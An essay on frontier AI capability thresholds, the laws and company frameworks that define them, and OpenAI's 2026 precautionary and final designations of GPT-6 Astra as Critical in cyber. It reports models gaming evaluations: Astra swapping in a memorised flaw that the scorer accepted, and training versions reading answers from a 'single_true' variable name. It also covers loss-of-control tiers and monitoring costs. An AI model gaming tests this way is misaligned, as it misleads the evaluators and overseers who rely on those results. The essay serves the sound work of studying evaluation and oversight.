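California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

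The law defines catastrophic risk but leaves each large developer to define what makes a model capable of causing it. Developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the EU code. Its upper two tiers for cyber attacks use nearly the same wording as High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*, but the two documents set very different thresholds for harm. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, $1 billion in damage is enough. In the *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could probably cause the smaller harm with much less skill, so it is odd that both documents describe the skill in nearly the same way.

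The legal document mentions reliability but gives no numbers. One example in the middle cyber tier is a model that shows "consistency in operations". In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model can "reliably" complete complex tasks with many steps. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would probably qualify as reliable, but the framework does not specify whether one that succeeds 60% of the time would.

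The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not define capability, but it required developers to test whether someone could increase the risk by modifying the model, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. These are largely the conditions that change measured success rates. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

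The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative, so a model could lose the label if others overtook it. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Regulators can check that figure without testing the model, but training compute is only a rough sign of what a model can do, and it doesn't account for the tools and tokens that people give the model later.

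### Being unable to rule a threshold out

Developers often have to act before their tests give a clear answer. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it.

An example shows why. Suppose that 99% of models above a threshold would pass a certain test, but so would 40% of models below it. Before the test, the evaluators think there is a 20% chance that their model is above the threshold. If the model fails, the chance falls to 0.4%:

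0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.004

If the model passes, the chance rises to only 38%:

0.2 × 0.99 / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.38

A model that fails the test is almost certainly below the threshold. If a model passes, evaluators can't rule out that it has reached the threshold, but they should still think it more likely that it hasn't.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 included both kinds of conclusion.

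| Date | Model | OpenAI's conclusion | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Could not rule out High | Released it with the safeguards for High |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Reaches Critical | Released it two days later with limits on advanced cyber work |

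OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cyber security but below High. OpenAI activated the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model might reach High, though the company had no definitive evidence that it did. But according to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" High. Someone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had established that the model reached that level.

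Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in use let it keep the weaker safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model just below a threshold could therefore need the stronger safeguards.

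The August announcement about Astra was also provisional. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to internal evaluations from the previous few days and to expert assessments, but gives no scores. The company promised to keep testing the model and to involve government agencies and AI safety organisations.

### The evidence that Astra reached Critical

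By September, OpenAI had considerably more evidence. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. As with pass@5, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely.

OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from the past and used that instead. The scorer counted this as a success, but it was poor evidence that Astra could work out a new attack.

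OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have memorised them.

In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account, using previously unknown flaws. These results come closest to the definition of Critical because they involve real, well-defended software. But a browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine are only a small sample of "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together and used judgement to generalise from a few systems to many.

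Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range supports the designation, particularly the part about attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. The result isn't conclusive, because no security team was defending the network.

### Evidence that a threshold has not been reached

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Evidence that the model gives substantial help in some realistic conditions is enough to show that it has reached CB-1. Showing that it has not reached CB-2 requires an inability argument, which must account for forms of help that the tests might have missed.

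OpenAI's biology tests of Astra are an example of this kind of evidence. OpenAI used several prediction tasks as proxies for the skills that a model at the Critical level would need, with unpublished laboratory data to make memorised answers less likely. Where OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained without refusals, the table shows the better of the two scores.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's score | OpenAI's provisional mark for Critical |
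|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells used in gene therapy would assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria would evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four marks, and on the first task it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. OpenAI argues that a low score on the protein task may indicate limited ability at the Critical level, because the task is narrower than designing something new. That argument holds if a model with Critical-level ability would almost certainly do well on the task.

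The marks themselves are less certain. OpenAI says they were difficult to set, and for three of the four tasks it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the experts had suggested 0.50 instead of 0.60 for the first task, Astra would have passed. The tests also measure the model's own predictions, but one of the two routes to Critical in biology involves helping an expert. A model that predicts poorly might still help an expert plan experiments or interpret results.

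The version of Astra without refusals scored 0.35 on the protein task, slightly below the ordinary version's 0.40. Evaluators who assume that removing refusals always gives the higher score would have underestimated Astra. OpenAI avoided this by reporting the better result.

An earlier test had a different fault. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI deliberately withheld how many would. Some versions of the model in training inferred that only one would from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, on which Astra itself had scored 0%.

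### The case for treating uncertainty as a yes

The main argument for precaution is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *q* be the probability that a model is above a threshold, *M* the cost of missing this, and *F* the cost of imposing safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Treating the model as above the threshold has the lower expected cost if

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, or equivalently *q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

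If a missed crossing would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once *q* exceeds 1%. In the earlier example, the 38% chance that the model was above the threshold after a pass would easily justify the safeguards, but the 0.4% chance after a failure would not.

Precaution also gives developers time to strengthen their protections. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and concluded 25 days later that it had. In the meantime, it strengthened its security, monitoring and safeguards. If it had waited for firm evidence, it would have continued working on a Critical model under weaker controls. Precaution is especially important because tests are most likely to miss a dangerous capability just after a system acquires it, as the model by Bova and colleagues suggests.

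The argument is strongest when safeguards impose little burden. OpenAI could treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High and still sell it. At Critical, the *Preparedness Framework* calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm could do far more harm. If that harm were ten times as great as before and the harm from a missed crossing were unchanged, the developer should act only once *q* exceeded about 9%.

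### The case against it

Precautions hinder some people who do nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix security flaws. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cyber security. If attackers have access to other capable models, keeping Astra from defenders could leave some networks less safe.

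Precautions also burden developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company also delayed research while it moved work to more secure systems. Some of this burden resulted from the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, so the precautionary decision does not account for all of it.

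Another objection is that the "cannot rule out" rule, applied literally, would put every model above every threshold, because no number of failed runs can exclude a capability completely. Developers avoid this by deciding how small a chance they will ignore, but the frameworks don't specify that number. A company could therefore be more cautious with one model than with another, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the evidence or the company's standards had changed.

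Precautionary labels can also become less informative. If High sometimes means that the developer found the capability and sometimes that it was unsure, people may start to ignore the label, especially if several models receive it and no disaster follows. A developer that has already applied the safeguards also has less reason to pay for tests that would establish whether the model has the capability. OpenAI nevertheless continued testing Astra and replaced its provisional finding with a firmer one.

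These objections are mostly about vague or permanent designations. OpenAI could answer several of them by publishing the probability at which it acts, clearly marking which designations are precautionary, and setting a date for further tests. These steps would not remove the burden on defenders, which OpenAI has tried to reduce by giving access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

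### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Outside evaluators may test a model, as Irregular did for Astra, but they don't decide whether it has reached a threshold.

The people who do this work can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if OpenAI is right, the dispute shows that outsiders can see little of a process they depend on.

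OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Two weeks later, it designated Astra as Critical under the 2025 definition. The 2025 framework does not specify which safeguards are sufficient for a Critical model, so outsiders had no published standard for checking OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards were good enough.

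OpenAI no longer relies on capability thresholds alone to decide when to proceed. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company now also requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended, which concerns propensity. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.
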